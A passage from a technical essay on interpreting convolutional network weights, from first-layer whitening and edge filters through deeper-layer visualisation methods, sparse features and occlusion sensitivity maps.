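If the labels don't determine the profile, the images and the training method are the obvious candidates. Chowers and Weiss work out the combined effect of the two for a very simple network, with one convolutional layer, no ReLU, and an output that averages the responses over all positions. The network is linear, so its output depends only on the average filter w̄ and the average patch p̄ of each image.

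Training starts near zero and repeatedly moves w̄ a small distance down the gradient of the squared error. The steps along each principal component form a geometric series, which after t steps adds up to

w̄ᵢ(t) = bᵢ × [1 − (1 − ηλᵢ²)ᵗ] / λᵢ²

up to a constant. Here η is the learning rate, λᵢ² is the average squared size of component i in the patches, and bᵢ measures how strongly that component goes together with the label. Chowers and Weiss assume that labels and components are uncorrelated. Any finite training set still contains accidental correlations, and their typical size is proportional to λᵢ. Putting λᵢ in place of bᵢ gives the predicted profile:

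eᵢ ∝ |1 − (1 − ηλᵢ²)ᵗ| / λᵢ

The labels have dropped out. Only the patches, the learning rate and the number of steps remain.

To see why the sensitivity peaks in the middle, suppose three components have λ equal to 10, 1 and 0.1, and the learning rate is 0.005.

| Component | λ | e after 1 step | e after 200 steps | e in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Intermediate | 1 | 0.005 | 0.63 | 1 |
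| Fine | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.10 | 10 |

At first the filters are most sensitive to the coarse component, because it is by far the strongest in the images. After 200 steps, their sensitivity to it has stopped growing, their sensitivity to the intermediate component has overtaken it, and their sensitivity to the fine component has hardly started to grow. If training went on forever, e would become proportional to 1/λ, so the filters would cancel out the differences in strength between the components.

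This is whitening, which removes the correlations between responses at different positions. These correlations are very high in photographs because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. Ordinary training stops long before whitening is complete, so only the stronger components are fully whitened.

Real networks partly whiten their input. Between points 10 pixels apart, the correlation was above 0.5 for the original colour values and almost the same for responses from random filters. For learned filters it fell to about 0.2, whereas perfect whitening would have brought it to zero.

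The formula also fits the profiles of real networks, with correlations of 0.94 on CIFAR-10, 0.96 on CelebA and 0.90 across five ImageNet models. Chowers and Weiss chose the number of steps t to get the best fit, so some of this agreement comes from tuning. But adjusting one number can't make the formula fit every curve, and its correlation with random starting weights was only about 0.1.

They also amplified one component in every patch, and the profile changed as the formula predicted. Then they sorted the CIFAR-10 images into ten new classes by how much of one component each image contained. With these labels, the correlation with the random-label profile dropped to around zero. So usefulness can shape the first layer when the task depends on something as simple as the strength of one wave. It doesn't for ordinary object classes, because they have almost no correlation with individual components.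 The network that detects artificially coloured photographs, with its unoriented colour filters, may be another exception.

The same reasoning probably helps explain the colour detectors, although the early work on sparse coding and ICA used greyscale images, so it isn't evidence for or against this. In most photographs the red, green and blue values at a pixel rise and fall together, so overall brightness varies a lot and the differences between colours vary much less. Partial whitening strengthens the response to those weaker differences. A filter that subtracts blue from red, for example, responds to them.

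### Why the energy profile can't explain an edge

This result leaves much about the filter pictures unexplained, because the energy profile describes the set of filters as a whole, and very different sets can have the same profile.

In a two-pixel image, the filters (1, 0) and (0, 1) each measure one pixel. Their sum and difference, each divided by √2, give two new filters, (0.71, 0.71), which measures overall brightness, and (0.71, −0.71), which measures contrast. Each new filter depends on both pixels, but for any input the sum of the two squared responses is the same as before, so the energy profile is also the same. Replacing the old pair with the new one is a rotation of the filter set. Rotation also preserves the measure of spatial correlation, which adds up the products of responses over all channels.

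Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, give a full-sized example. A set of filters W whitens the patches x if

WᵀW = ⟨xxᵀ⟩⁻¹

where the brackets mean an average over patches. Many sets satisfy this equation, and all of them have the same energy profile. One solution uses PCA and gives waves across the whole patch. Another, called ZCA, gives tiny spots with a surround of opposite sign, all identical except for their position. ICA, when it succeeds, gives mostly localised edges. Anyone who saw the three pictures side by side would take them for three different kinds of network.

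The filters differ in how sparse their responses are. Excess kurtosis, which measures this, is zero for a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and positive when most values are close to zero and a few are very large. In the 1996 experiments, the average was 3.74 for PCA filters, 4.5 for ZCA and 10.04 for ICA.

The linear theory has an even bigger problem with individual filters, because its derivation gives every filter exactly the same update at every step. After training, each filter would be its random starting weights plus a change shared by all the filters. If training started from very small weights, AlexNet's figure would then show 96 nearly identical filters. The filters in the figure differ, probably in large part because of the ReLU. It acts on each filter's response separately, so different filters are active on different patches and receive different updates. With a ReLU, rotating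 the filter set also changes what the next layer receives.

Chowers and Weiss therefore have a good explanation for why trained filters look smooth and respond to stripes of medium width, but not for why a single filter contains a single edge. Their random-label runs don't explain this either, because a matching energy profile doesn't show that the individual filters looked like edges.

### Where the localised shapes come from

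The most direct evidence on filter shape comes from artificial images. In *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) trained a network with 100 hidden units to distinguish images with short-range correlations between pixels from images with longer-range ones. The network was fully connected, so its design didn't limit any unit to one part of the image. About half the units still developed localised weights, while the weights of the rest formed waves across the whole image.

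Then they replaced the images with Gaussian ones that had the same pairwise correlations but no sharp edges. The network still learned the task almost as well, but none of its units became localised. The linear theory uses only pairwise correlations, so it would make the same prediction for both sets of images.

Something similar seems to happen in AlexNet. In *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025) measured the excess kurtosis of first-layer responses in three convolutional networks as they trained on ImageNet. It began near zero and rose sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. In AlexNet, recognisable Gabor-like filters formed at the same time, and later training sharpened them. At the original AlexNet's batch size, 10,000 steps is little more than one pass through the images. The results show that ordinary training on labels ends up near the ICA solution,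 even though the objective has no term for it. The timing doesn't prove that training selected for sparse responses, since any edge filter gives sparse responses on photographs.

The mechanism is still unclear. In *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025) derived equations for a single ReLU unit early in training on a task like Ingrosso and Goldt's. Weights that are already large in one neighbourhood grow faster than the rest if the pixel values have clearly negative excess kurtosis, as they do when most pixels are either very bright or very dark. The equations predicted exactly where the peak would form in 26 of 28 runs. With clearly positive excess kurtosis, the unit learned a wave instead of a peak.

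ICA doesn't have this restriction. In the same study it produced localised filters from data with an excess kurtosis of 7.66, so it can't be a complete model of supervised training. In Ingrosso and Goldt's network, which was trained on artificial images, the excess kurtosis of the responses fell as the weights became localised, while Ricci and colleagues saw it rise with ImageNet photographs. The artificial images may therefore produce localised weights by a different mechanism. Lufkin and colleagues also acknowledge that their model doesn't produce orientation, the most obvious feature of AlexNet's filters.

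### Small images and vision transformers

Edge filters are not universal, even in convolutional networks. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, the 2026 study of brain scans, examined first-layer filters under five conditions: ordinary training, three alternative learning rules, and no training. It describes the filters in every condition as patches of opposing colours rather than oriented Gabor patterns. It also scores how strongly each filter concentrates on one frequency. Filters from ordinary training averaged 1.99 and random filters 1.73, with standard deviations of about 0.5, so the two groups overlap heavily. If the same description fits trained and untrained filters, the coloured patches are poor evidence of learning.

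The paper attributes the pattern to training on CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide. This can't fully explain it, because Bertoni, Montobbio and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs*, trained a network on greyscale versions of the same images, and its 7×7 filters could be approximated by Gabor functions. Their network also had an extra layer in front with a single 11×11 filter, which became a spot with an opposing surround during training, much like the ZCA whitening filters. Colour may explain part of the difference between the two studies, but the networks also differed in other ways.

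Vision transformers, which came into wide use after 2020, process images without a stack of convolutional layers. They usually start by cutting the image into square patches, often 16×16 pixels, and multiplying every patch by the same weights. This is equivalent to a convolution with a stride as large as the filter, so the weights can be drawn the same way as AlexNet's.

We have less reason to expect each picture to show a neat edge, though, because no ReLU follows this step. Apart from a normalisation, the next operations are linear and mix all the channels, so they could undo almost any rotation of the filters. A transformer could therefore use edge information heavily while spreading each edge pattern over many filters. Looking at the principal components of the whole filter set would be a fairer test than looking at each picture separately. This argument is based on the architecture,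 and details of training could still favour some rotations over others.

### What a tidy filter picture is evidence for

Smooth first-layer filters are good evidence that gradient descent has had time to change the layer, and that neighbouring pixels in the training images were strongly correlated, as they are in photographs. They are poor evidence that the network has learned to recognise anything, because if a programming error shuffled the training labels, the first layer would probably look as smooth as usual even though the network would do no better than chance on new photographs.

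Noisy filters can also be misleading. In the frozen-layer experiment, the first-layer filters were noise, but the deep networks still classified CIFAR-10 images about as well as normally trained networks. Noisy filters are a warning sign only if the first layer was meant to be trained.

Localised edge filters suggest that the training images had sharp boundaries, which pairwise correlations can't capture, and that the training method was able to pick them up. The filters are still evidence about the images more than the task. Two networks with almost identical first-layer filters could sort the same photographs into completely different classes because the weights in their later layers differ.

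## Reading the weights of deeper layers

The weights that distinguish classes such as leopards and cherries are mostly in AlexNet's later layers, where filters have too many channels to draw as single colour pictures. The second layer has 256 filters, each 5×5×48, so drawing every channel as a separate grey grid takes 12,288 grids of 5×5 pixels. The third layer has 384 filters, each 3×3×256, and would need 98,304 grids.

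A computer can sort that many grids, so their number is the smaller problem. The bigger one is knowing what each input channel detects. The channel's number is no help, because training puts the channels in no particular order. Swapping two first-layer filters on the same graphics card, along with the matching channels in the second layer, would leave the network's scores almost unchanged. (Not quite, because AlexNet's normalisation acts on channels with neighbouring numbers.)

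The signs of weights are easier to interpret in the second layer than in the first. Pixel values can be negative after preprocessing, but second-layer inputs can't be, because they have passed through a ReLU. Activity in a channel therefore always raises the filter's response if the weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative.

### From grey grids to expanded weights

Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, describe several ways around these problems, with examples from InceptionV1. The simplest is to keep the grey grids but show only a few of them. If w(u, v, c) is one filter's weight at row u and column v of input channel c, then fixing c leaves a 5×5 matrix to draw. The filter's response is a sum over these matrices:

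z(i, j) = b + Σ [ Σ w(u, v, c) · h(i + u, j + v, c) ]

The outer sum runs over the 48 channels and the inner sum over the 25 positions, and h is the pooled output of the first layer. Each bracket is the contribution of one channel. These contributions add up, so a reader can study each grid separately, usually starting with those that have the largest weights.

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) compresses all the channels into one colour picture. Rearrange the filter as a matrix M with a row for each of the 25 positions and a column for each of the 48 channels, then find two smaller matrices whose product comes close to it:

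M ≈ PQ, where P is 25×3 and Q is 3×48

Each row of Q is a fixed mixture of channels, called a factor, and P holds the amount of each factor at each position. Displaying the three columns of P as red, green and blue gives a 5×5 colour picture. A screen can't display negative amounts, so P must be non-negative. Weights can be positive or negative, and *Visualizing Weights* recommends a one-sided version of NMF, presumably one that allows negative values in Q.

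Take a filter with three positions in a row and four input channels. The first two channels detect fine texture and the last two detect smooth areas.

| Position | Weights for the four channels | Amount of factor 1 | Amount of factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Middle | 1, 0.5, 1, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Right | 0, 0, 1, 2 | 0 | 1 |

Here two factors, (1, 0.5, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 2), reproduce all twelve weights exactly. With the first shown in red and the second in green, the picture runs from red through yellow to green. It shows that the weights differ between the filter's two sides, but it doesn't show that red stands for texture. Three factors rarely reproduce a real filter's weights exactly, so pictures of real filters also omit some information about the weights.

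To find out what a channel or factor stands for, the usual tool is feature visualisation. It starts from a random image x and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise a unit's activation a:

x ← x + η ∂a/∂x

where η is the step size. The final image serves as a label beside the unit's grid. *Visualizing Weights* compares these labels to the variable names a programmer makes up when reverse-engineering a compiled program. For AlexNet's second layer, the optimisation is hardly necessary, since the first-layer filter pictures can serve as labels.

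The same procedure works for any weighted combination of channels. Using a row of Q gives a label for one colour in an NMF picture. Using a row of M gives an image of what the filter responds to at one position, and repeating this for every position gives a grid of images. For a car unit in InceptionV1, the grid showed windows at the top and wheels at the bottom.

The last method skips over layers. If a unit computes W₂ · ReLU(W₁x), where W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices of two successive layers, its expanded weights are the product

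E = W₂W₁

which treats the ReLU as if it weren't there. In AlexNet, this turns a second-layer filter back into a colour image, if one also drops the normalisation and replaces max-pooling with averaging:

E(p) = (1/9) Σ w(u, c) · f(p − 8u − 4q, c)

Here p is a pixel, f(·, c) is first-layer filter c, u runs over the 5×5 positions and q over the 3×3 pooling window. The 4 is the first layer's stride in pixels, and the 8 is the distance between neighbouring pooled responses. The formula adds up shifted copies of every first-layer filter, each scaled by its second-layer weight. The result is 51×51 pixels, the size of the unit's receptive field.

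*Visualizing Weights* computes the expanded weights by replacing each nonlinear step with the closest linear one and taking the gradient, so there is no need to find out how the program stores its weights. The method is especially useful in InceptionV1, where many layers first compress their input into a few channels. These channels tend to mix unrelated features, so it is easier to multiply through them to the wider layer behind. Expanded weights can also make a unit easier to describe. One unit in the layer called mixed3b receives its strongest weights from several units that compare black-and-white areas with coloured ones. Its expanded weights to an earlier layer show that the combined effect is a response to the absence of colour in the centre.

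### Curves and blurred backgrounds in InceptionV1

The best-studied deep units are the curve detectors in mixed3b. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a family of units that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at its own angle. Their main inputs are smaller curve detectors and line detectors in earlier layers. The grid of weights from an early curve detector to a later one at the same angle has positive weights along a curve and small or negative weights around it, so the later unit responds when short pieces of curve line up along a longer one. Early detectors at the opposite angle have negative weights along the same path, and the whole pattern rotates with the angle of the later unit.

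A neat grid could be misleading if people chose only the weights that fit their explanation, so *Zoom In* also uses other evidence. This includes photographs that activate the units strongly, artificial curves at many angles, and rotated photographs, which activate one curve unit after another as they turn. The most demanding test is in *Curve Circuits* (2021), which describes curve detectors built entirely by hand from the algorithm found in the weights. Their responses to artificial curves approximate those of the real units across a range of angles and radii. This is good evidence that the algorithm is enough to detect curves, but weaker evidence that the real units do nothing else. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that they don't understand the role of many smaller weights.

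High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side of their receptive field and smooth areas on the other, a contrast common at the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. When *Visualizing Weights* applied NMF to the weights of six such units, two factors explained much of the pattern. One factor combined units that respond to fine texture, and the other combined units that respond to smooth areas. The six detectors differ in the direction in which these factors are arranged.

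Olah and colleagues found both families in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network as well as in InceptionV1. They call this evidence anecdotal because they didn't systematically compare the units' weights across networks.

### Horizontal bands

NMF pictures can also reveal a pattern across a whole layer. In the last convolutional layer of InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19, the filters consist of horizontal stripes. The stripes are so uniform that Petrov, Voss and colleagues at first suspected a bug (*Weight Banding*, 2021). AlexNet's last convolutional layer has no such stripes.

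They trace the difference to global average pooling, which replaces each H×W feature map with its average:

g = (1/HW) Σ h(i, j)

After this averaging step, the network has no direct record of where in the image a response occurred. AlexNet instead keeps a 6×6 grid after its last pooling layer, and its sixth layer has separate weights for each position. These weights vary strongly from top to bottom. Vertical position matters in photographs because the sky is usually above the grass. A filter with horizontal bands responds to one thing above another, so its average response still contains some information about vertical layout. Petrov and colleagues propose that the bands are a learned way of preserving this information before pooling removes it.

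To test the idea, they trained a simplified network with global average pooling and changed one thing at a time.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Horizontal bands in the last convolutional layer |
| Training images rotated by 90 degrees | Vertical bands |
| No global average pooling | No bands |
| Averaging along each row only | No bands in the last layer, but clear bands in the one before |

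The rotation shows that the bands come from the photographs and not from a numerical fault. Removing the pooling also gave the final layer 49 times as many weights, and the network overfitted, which makes that comparison harder to interpret. The last result does not fit the hypothesis well, because averaging along rows preserves vertical position and should have made bands unnecessary anywhere in the network.

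Rotating the images also rotated the bands in all three standard networks. Removing the pooling eliminated the bands in InceptionV1 and ResNet50 but not in VGG19. As published, VGG19 has no global average pooling and, like AlexNet, ends with max-pooling and fully connected layers. The link to global average pooling is therefore probably real, but something else must also be able to produce bands.

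### When an expanded weight is zero

Expanded weights ignore the ReLU, and sometimes the ReLU does all the work. The smallest example has one input and two hidden units:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The first-layer weights are 1 and −1, and the second-layer weights are both 1, so the expanded weight is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0.

| x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | y | Prediction from the expanded weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
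| −3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The output is the absolute value of x. It depends on x everywhere, but the expanded weight suggests no connection at all.

For a two-layer network without biases, it is possible to work out exactly what goes missing. Let the output be y(x) = Σ aᵢ ReLU(wᵢ · x), where wᵢ holds the first-layer weights of hidden unit i and aᵢ is its weight in the second layer. Because ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t for any number t,

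y(x) − y(−x) = Σ aᵢ (wᵢ · x) = Ex

The expanded weights give the difference between a unit's response to a patch and its response to the patch's photographic negative, so any part of the response that is the same for both cancels out. For example, a unit that responds to an edge only when the left side is brighter will have clear expanded weights, but a unit that responds whichever side is brighter may have none.

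InceptionV1's boundary detectors have this problem. They respond to a change between fine and smooth texture in either direction by adding up high-low frequency detectors that face opposite ways. *Visualizing Weights* follows the path from one earlier unit to a boundary detector. The earlier unit strongly excites some of the high-low frequency detectors in between and strongly inhibits others. These effects cancel in the expanded weights, so the earlier unit appears irrelevant.

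One remedy is to calculate the gradient for particular inputs. In the small example, the gradient is −1 at x = −3 and 1 at x = 2, so the dependence is visible again. Averaging the two slopes would mostly hide it, so we need to keep the individual cases or look for the largest gradient any input can produce. Either way, the result depends on a choice of inputs, which loses the main attraction of weight pictures, that they can be made without any inputs.

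### Units with several meanings and weights with little size

One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic because no single label fits it. If two polysemantic units are connected, a single weight represents every pairing of their meanings, which is 25 pairings if each unit has five.

Olah and colleagues used the weights to trace one case of mixed features. InceptionV1 has a fairly pure car unit in a layer called mixed4c, which responds to car windows in the upper part of its input area and wheels in the lower part. The next layer spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs. The researchers call this superposition and suggest that it saves units, since a later layer can still separate the two features as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

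If a feature is a mixture of units, its connections are still readable in principle. With d as a mixture of units in one layer, e as a mixture in the next and W as the weights between them at one position, the weight between the two features is

eᵀWd

The hard part is finding the right mixtures. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations h as a sum of a few directions dᵢ from a long list:

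h ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(h) dᵢ

where fᵢ is the strength of feature i and is usually zero. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained these on five early layers. They found curve detectors at angles where no single unit had one, and split a unit that responds to two very different curves mainly into two separate curve features and a remaining double one. The double feature weakened as the penalty on using many features increased, so it may be a failure of the method. Gorton presents these results as examples and not as a systematic survey. In deeper layers, where mixed units had held back the earlier work, *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes a circuit with separate features for animals facing left and right.

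Even the clean curve detectors may be a somewhat arbitrary way of dividing the layer. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that groups directions into blocks, and a single block stayed active for curves at every angle. Three patterns, which repeat once, twice and three times per full turn, accounted for 89% of the block's variance. On this view, each curve unit samples a continuous range of angles, which would also explain why the weights rotate smoothly from one unit to the next.

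Small weights pose a different problem. Suppose a second-layer AlexNet filter has ten weights of 0.1 and 1,190 of magnitude 0.005, and every input is 1. The ten large weights add up to 1. If the small ones are all positive, they add up to 5.95 and dominate the response. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel and typically add up to about 0.17 in either direction. A reader who looks only at the ten largest weights can't tell these cases apart. *Visualizing Weights* leaves open how much of a network's behaviour depends on small weights.

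Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, tested how well weight size identifies the connections that matter. They took 60 filters from each of several networks, including AlexNet, and removed most of the grids leading to each one. Then they measured how closely the filter's responses to 2,000 photographs still matched the originals. Keeping the grids with the largest weights worked worse than keeping those with the highest gradient-based scores. One such score averages

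|w · ∂f/∂w|

over a grid's weights, where f is the response of the target filter. A large weight scores low if it feeds a unit that hardly affects the target. Many filters could keep roughly the same responses with only a small share of their grids, so the long tail may matter less than it could. But someone who picks grids by size alone will often pick the wrong ones.

### Statistics of 1.4 billion small filters

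Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *CNN Filter DB*, studied the shapes of the grids in bulk rather than what individual units detect. They collected 1,464,797,156 grids from 647 trained networks, covering 11 tasks and 71 training datasets. They call each 3×3 grid a filter, although it is only the part of a filter that applies to one input channel. By that count, AlexNet's third layer has 98,304 filters.

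Their first measure, sparsity, is the share of a layer's grids whose nine weights are all close to zero:

S = (number of near-zero grids) / (input channels × output channels)

The second measures variety. Principal component analysis finds the nine patterns that make up the grids in a layer, along with the share aᵢ of the variance that each one explains. The entropy is then

H = −Σ aᵢ log₁₀ aᵢ

If every grid is a scaled copy of one pattern, H is 0. Two equally important patterns give 0.30, and nine give 0.95, the maximum. Random weights give values near the maximum, so a very high H suggests an untrained layer, while a very low one suggests that most of the grids are redundant. Across the whole collection, H averaged 0.69, falling from 0.75 in early layers to 0.5 in late ones. Sparsity averaged 0.12 but varied widely. In 56.5% of layers, under 1% of the grids were near zero, while in 9.9%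 of layers more than half were.

| Networks | Near-zero grids | Variety of patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet classifiers | Some, including in deep layers | Falls with depth |
| Networks too large for their task | Many more, increasing with depth | Falls faster, to almost none in some deep layers |
| Networks trained for robustness | Almost none in deeper layers | Higher throughout |

Gavrikov and Keuper trained the oversized networks, which were standard designs, on small, simple images where even the smallest version did almost perfectly. They presume that regularisation shrinks the weights these networks don't need. Robust training, which teaches a network to withstand small harmful changes to its input, seems to use more of the network's capacity. These comparisons offer a quick test of whether a layer could be smaller, but the researchers found no cut-off for sparsity or low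 variety that suits every network.

Otherwise, the shapes differed little between tasks and kinds of image. Networks trained on medical scans stood out, but mainly because many of their layers were nearly empty. Classifiers differed most in their first and last layers. The sample leans heavily towards ImageNet, which supplied the training data for 355 classifiers, so the similarity may partly reflect which networks people publish.

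### Similar shapes, different connections

If the grids look alike whatever the task, most of the information about the task must be in the choice of channels they connect. A grid with a bright left column could act on a channel that detects fur or one that detects wheels, and the statistics above would not change.

Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, separated the two. They trained a version of VGG-11 with 7×7 filters on ImageNet and calculated the main spatial patterns of the grids in each layer. From the second layer on, the leading patterns were nearly the same at every depth. They also appeared with 3×3 and 5×5 filters, with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and with random labels. Like the energy profile in the first layer, this result describes a whole set of grids and doesn't imply that individual grids match.

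Next they built a network whose spatial filters were fixed to five of these patterns and their negatives, so training could change only how the channels were mixed. This network recovered most of the normal network's performance. An NMF picture of a deep filter may therefore show a shape that almost any trained network would have, while the labels beside it contain most of what is specific to the network.

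Comparing the channel weights of two networks takes more work, because their units are different and in a different order. Guth and Ménard first ran the same images through both and looked for the rotation A that best maps one set of activations φ onto the other, φ′:

minimise the average of ‖Aφ(x) − φ′(x)‖²

After this alignment, networks trained on different sets of photographs had similar channel weights over many layers, with less agreement towards the output. The similarity between networks trained on true labels and networks trained on random labels was only about 0.2, on a scale where 0 is the level for a random rotation and 1 is about the best that a finite number of units allows. The labels therefore affect how deeper layers combine their channels, although they hardly affect the energy profile of the first layer.

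Some newer networks use depthwise-separable layers, which give each channel a single spatial filter and then mix the channels with 1×1 filters. With 3×3 spatial filters and 256 channels in and out, such a layer has 67,840 weights (2,304 spatial and 65,536 mixing), compared with 589,824 for an ordinary 3×3 layer. There are also only 256 grids to draw. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) examines a hypothesis that eight "master key" filters can serve such networks, and compares them with idealised receptive fields from scale-space theory, a mathematical account of how to analyse images at different levels of blur. Even if eight shapes are enough, the 65,536 mixing weights still need labels.

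### Weight reading in 2025 and 2026

Few researchers now try to understand a large vision model one grid of weights at a time. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) calls manual analysis of weights and activations impractical at that scale and searches for circuits automatically. Much of the newer work concerns transformers, where researchers may read the weights of a substitute model instead of the transformer's own.

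Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, trained such substitutes, called cross-layer transcoders, to reproduce part of the computation in three vision transformers using sparse features. Each feature has an encoder, the weights that detect it, and decoders, the weights through which it affects later layers. The connection from feature s to feature t is the product of the two, summed over the layers l between them:

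w(s→t) = (Σ decoder(s, l)) · encoder(t)

This is the same as an expanded weight, and it can mislead in a similar way because two features that never occur together can still have a large weight between them. Chen and colleagues therefore multiplied each weight by the share of cases in which both features are active. To test the adjusted weights, they picked the ten features with the strongest connections for each of 50 ImageNet classes, replaced them with their average values, and measured accuracy.

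| Model | Original accuracy | Random features replaced | Chosen by weight alone | Chosen by weight and co-activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| DINO | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Supervised transformer | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

The weights alone picked out features that mattered, but adding data on which features occur together worked better in all three models. Replacing random features changed accuracy by 0.03 to 0.06, so the difference of 0.05 between the two methods in DINO may not mean much. The differences in the other two models are much larger.

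Another approach is to train a network so that there are fewer weights to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this with language models trained on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept, until about 1 in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. The circuits that performed a set of simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall performance. One circuit, which chooses the right quotation mark to close a piece of text, has nine connections.

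Most of the remaining weights are unexplained. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) had a language model write a short description of when each weight matters and tested the description on new text. The descriptions held up for 15% of the sampled nonzero weights in one sparse model and 9.6% in another, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models.

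Applying this to vision would mean changing the size of the layers. If AlexNet's second layer kept 1 in 1,000 of its weights, it would have about 307 left, or little more than one per filter. Gao and colleagues avoid this by making their sparse models much wider, which makes them very inefficient to train and run. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, reports that sparse models are still hard to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. AlexNet's five convolutional layers have only 2.3 million weights in total, so the loss of accuracy would probably be the bigger concern for a network that small.

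Hamblin and colleagues tried a milder version on AlexNet itself, adding a training penalty that pushed whole grids and filters towards zero. Even in that network, selecting by gradient-based scores gave better circuits than selecting by weight size.

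## Sliding a patch over an image and recording the change in output

The weights are the same for every photograph, so finding the part of one photograph that produced a high score takes occlusion instead. With a square patch, the procedure is:

1. Run the original image through the network and note the score for one class.
2. Cover a square in the top left corner with a fill value such as grey.
3. Run the altered image through the network and subtract its score from the original one.
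4. Uncover the square, move it along by the stride, and repeat until it has been everywhere.
5. Draw the differences as a heat map.

The value for the patch at position (i, j) is therefore

D(i, j) = s(x) − s(x with the patch at (i, j) hidden)

where x is the image and s is the score for the chosen class. The lecture slides by Fleuret, in *Visualizing the processing in the input*, have examples from VGG19. Hiding a labrador's head lowers the "labrador" score sharply. For an elephant, the ears matter most, and for a car, the front and back.

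The simplest map draws each value at the centre of its patch. Another option is to give every pixel p the average over all the patches that cover it:

A(p) = (1/n(p)) Σ D(i, j)

where n(p) is the number of those patches. Butkus, Garzón Gupta and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, do this with a 5×5 window that moves one pixel at a time over 32-pixel images, so a pixel away from the borders averages 25 measurements.

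The pseudo-code in *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) adds up the relative drops in probability instead, then scales the map to a total of 1. On a regular grid, adding gives higher values to pixels that more patches cover. If a 32-pixel patch moves in steps of 16, most pixels lie under four patches but a corner pixel lies under only one. Even if the network were equally sensitive everywhere, the map would be four times brighter in the middle than in the corners.

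### What a map costs

Every patch position needs its own run through the network, called a forward pass. A patch fits across the image as many times as an unpadded filter of the same width and stride, and the number of passes is the square of that. For a 224-pixel image and a 32-pixel patch, a stride of 16 gives (224 − 32)/16 + 1 = 13 positions per side:

| Stride | Positions per side | Forward passes |
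|---|---|---|
| 32 | 7 | 49 |
| 16 | 13 | 169 |
| 8 | 25 | 625 |
| 2 | 97 | 9,409 |
| 1 | 193 | 37,249 |

The original image needs one more pass. Halving the stride roughly quadruples the number of passes, while the patch size hardly affects it. A 16-pixel patch with a stride of 16 needs 196 passes. Fleuret's maps use a 32-pixel patch and a stride of 2, so their number of passes is near the high end.

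This is rarely a problem for a single photograph, because a graphics card can process many altered copies at once, but it becomes one for large collections. *Beyond Occlusion* (Krebs, Obdržálek and colleagues, 2025) timed occlusion in a system that looks for prostate cancer in microscope slides. Occlusion took 1.06 seconds per image tile, compared with 0.04 to 0.11 seconds for four methods that need only one pass. For all 87 slides, switching to one of the four cut the time from 3.3 days to 2 hours.

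There is also a shortcut that stays closer to occlusion itself. *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks* (2022) estimates the score of each altered image from the gradient at the original one:

s(x′) ≈ s(x) + Σ (∂s/∂xₖ)(x′ₖ − xₖ)

One forward and one backward pass then give an estimate for every patch position. Even a small patch can change the pixels under it a great deal, so its small size is not enough to justify the estimate, which does not account for any ReLU that switches off as the pixels change. For example, if the score is ReLU(x − 5) and x = 8, the score is 3 and the gradient is 1. The estimated drop from setting x to 0 is therefore 8, but the score actually drops by 3.

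### How patch size and stride limit the map

If the score were a sum of contributions from individual pixels, D would be the total contribution of the pixels under the patch. The map would then be a picture of those contributions, blurred over the width of the patch.

A wide patch can put the map's brightest spot in the wrong place. If a dog's eyes are 20 pixels apart and the patch is 32 pixels wide, the patch hides both eyes whenever its centre is within 6 pixels of the midpoint between them. If only the eyes mattered, the map would peak on the bridge of the nose. A smaller stride would sample that peak more finely but wouldn't split it into one peak for each eye.

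With a coarse stride of 16, the map has only 13×13 values. Software usually enlarges it to the size of the photograph and fills the gaps with smooth shading, which is a guess at the values between the measured points.

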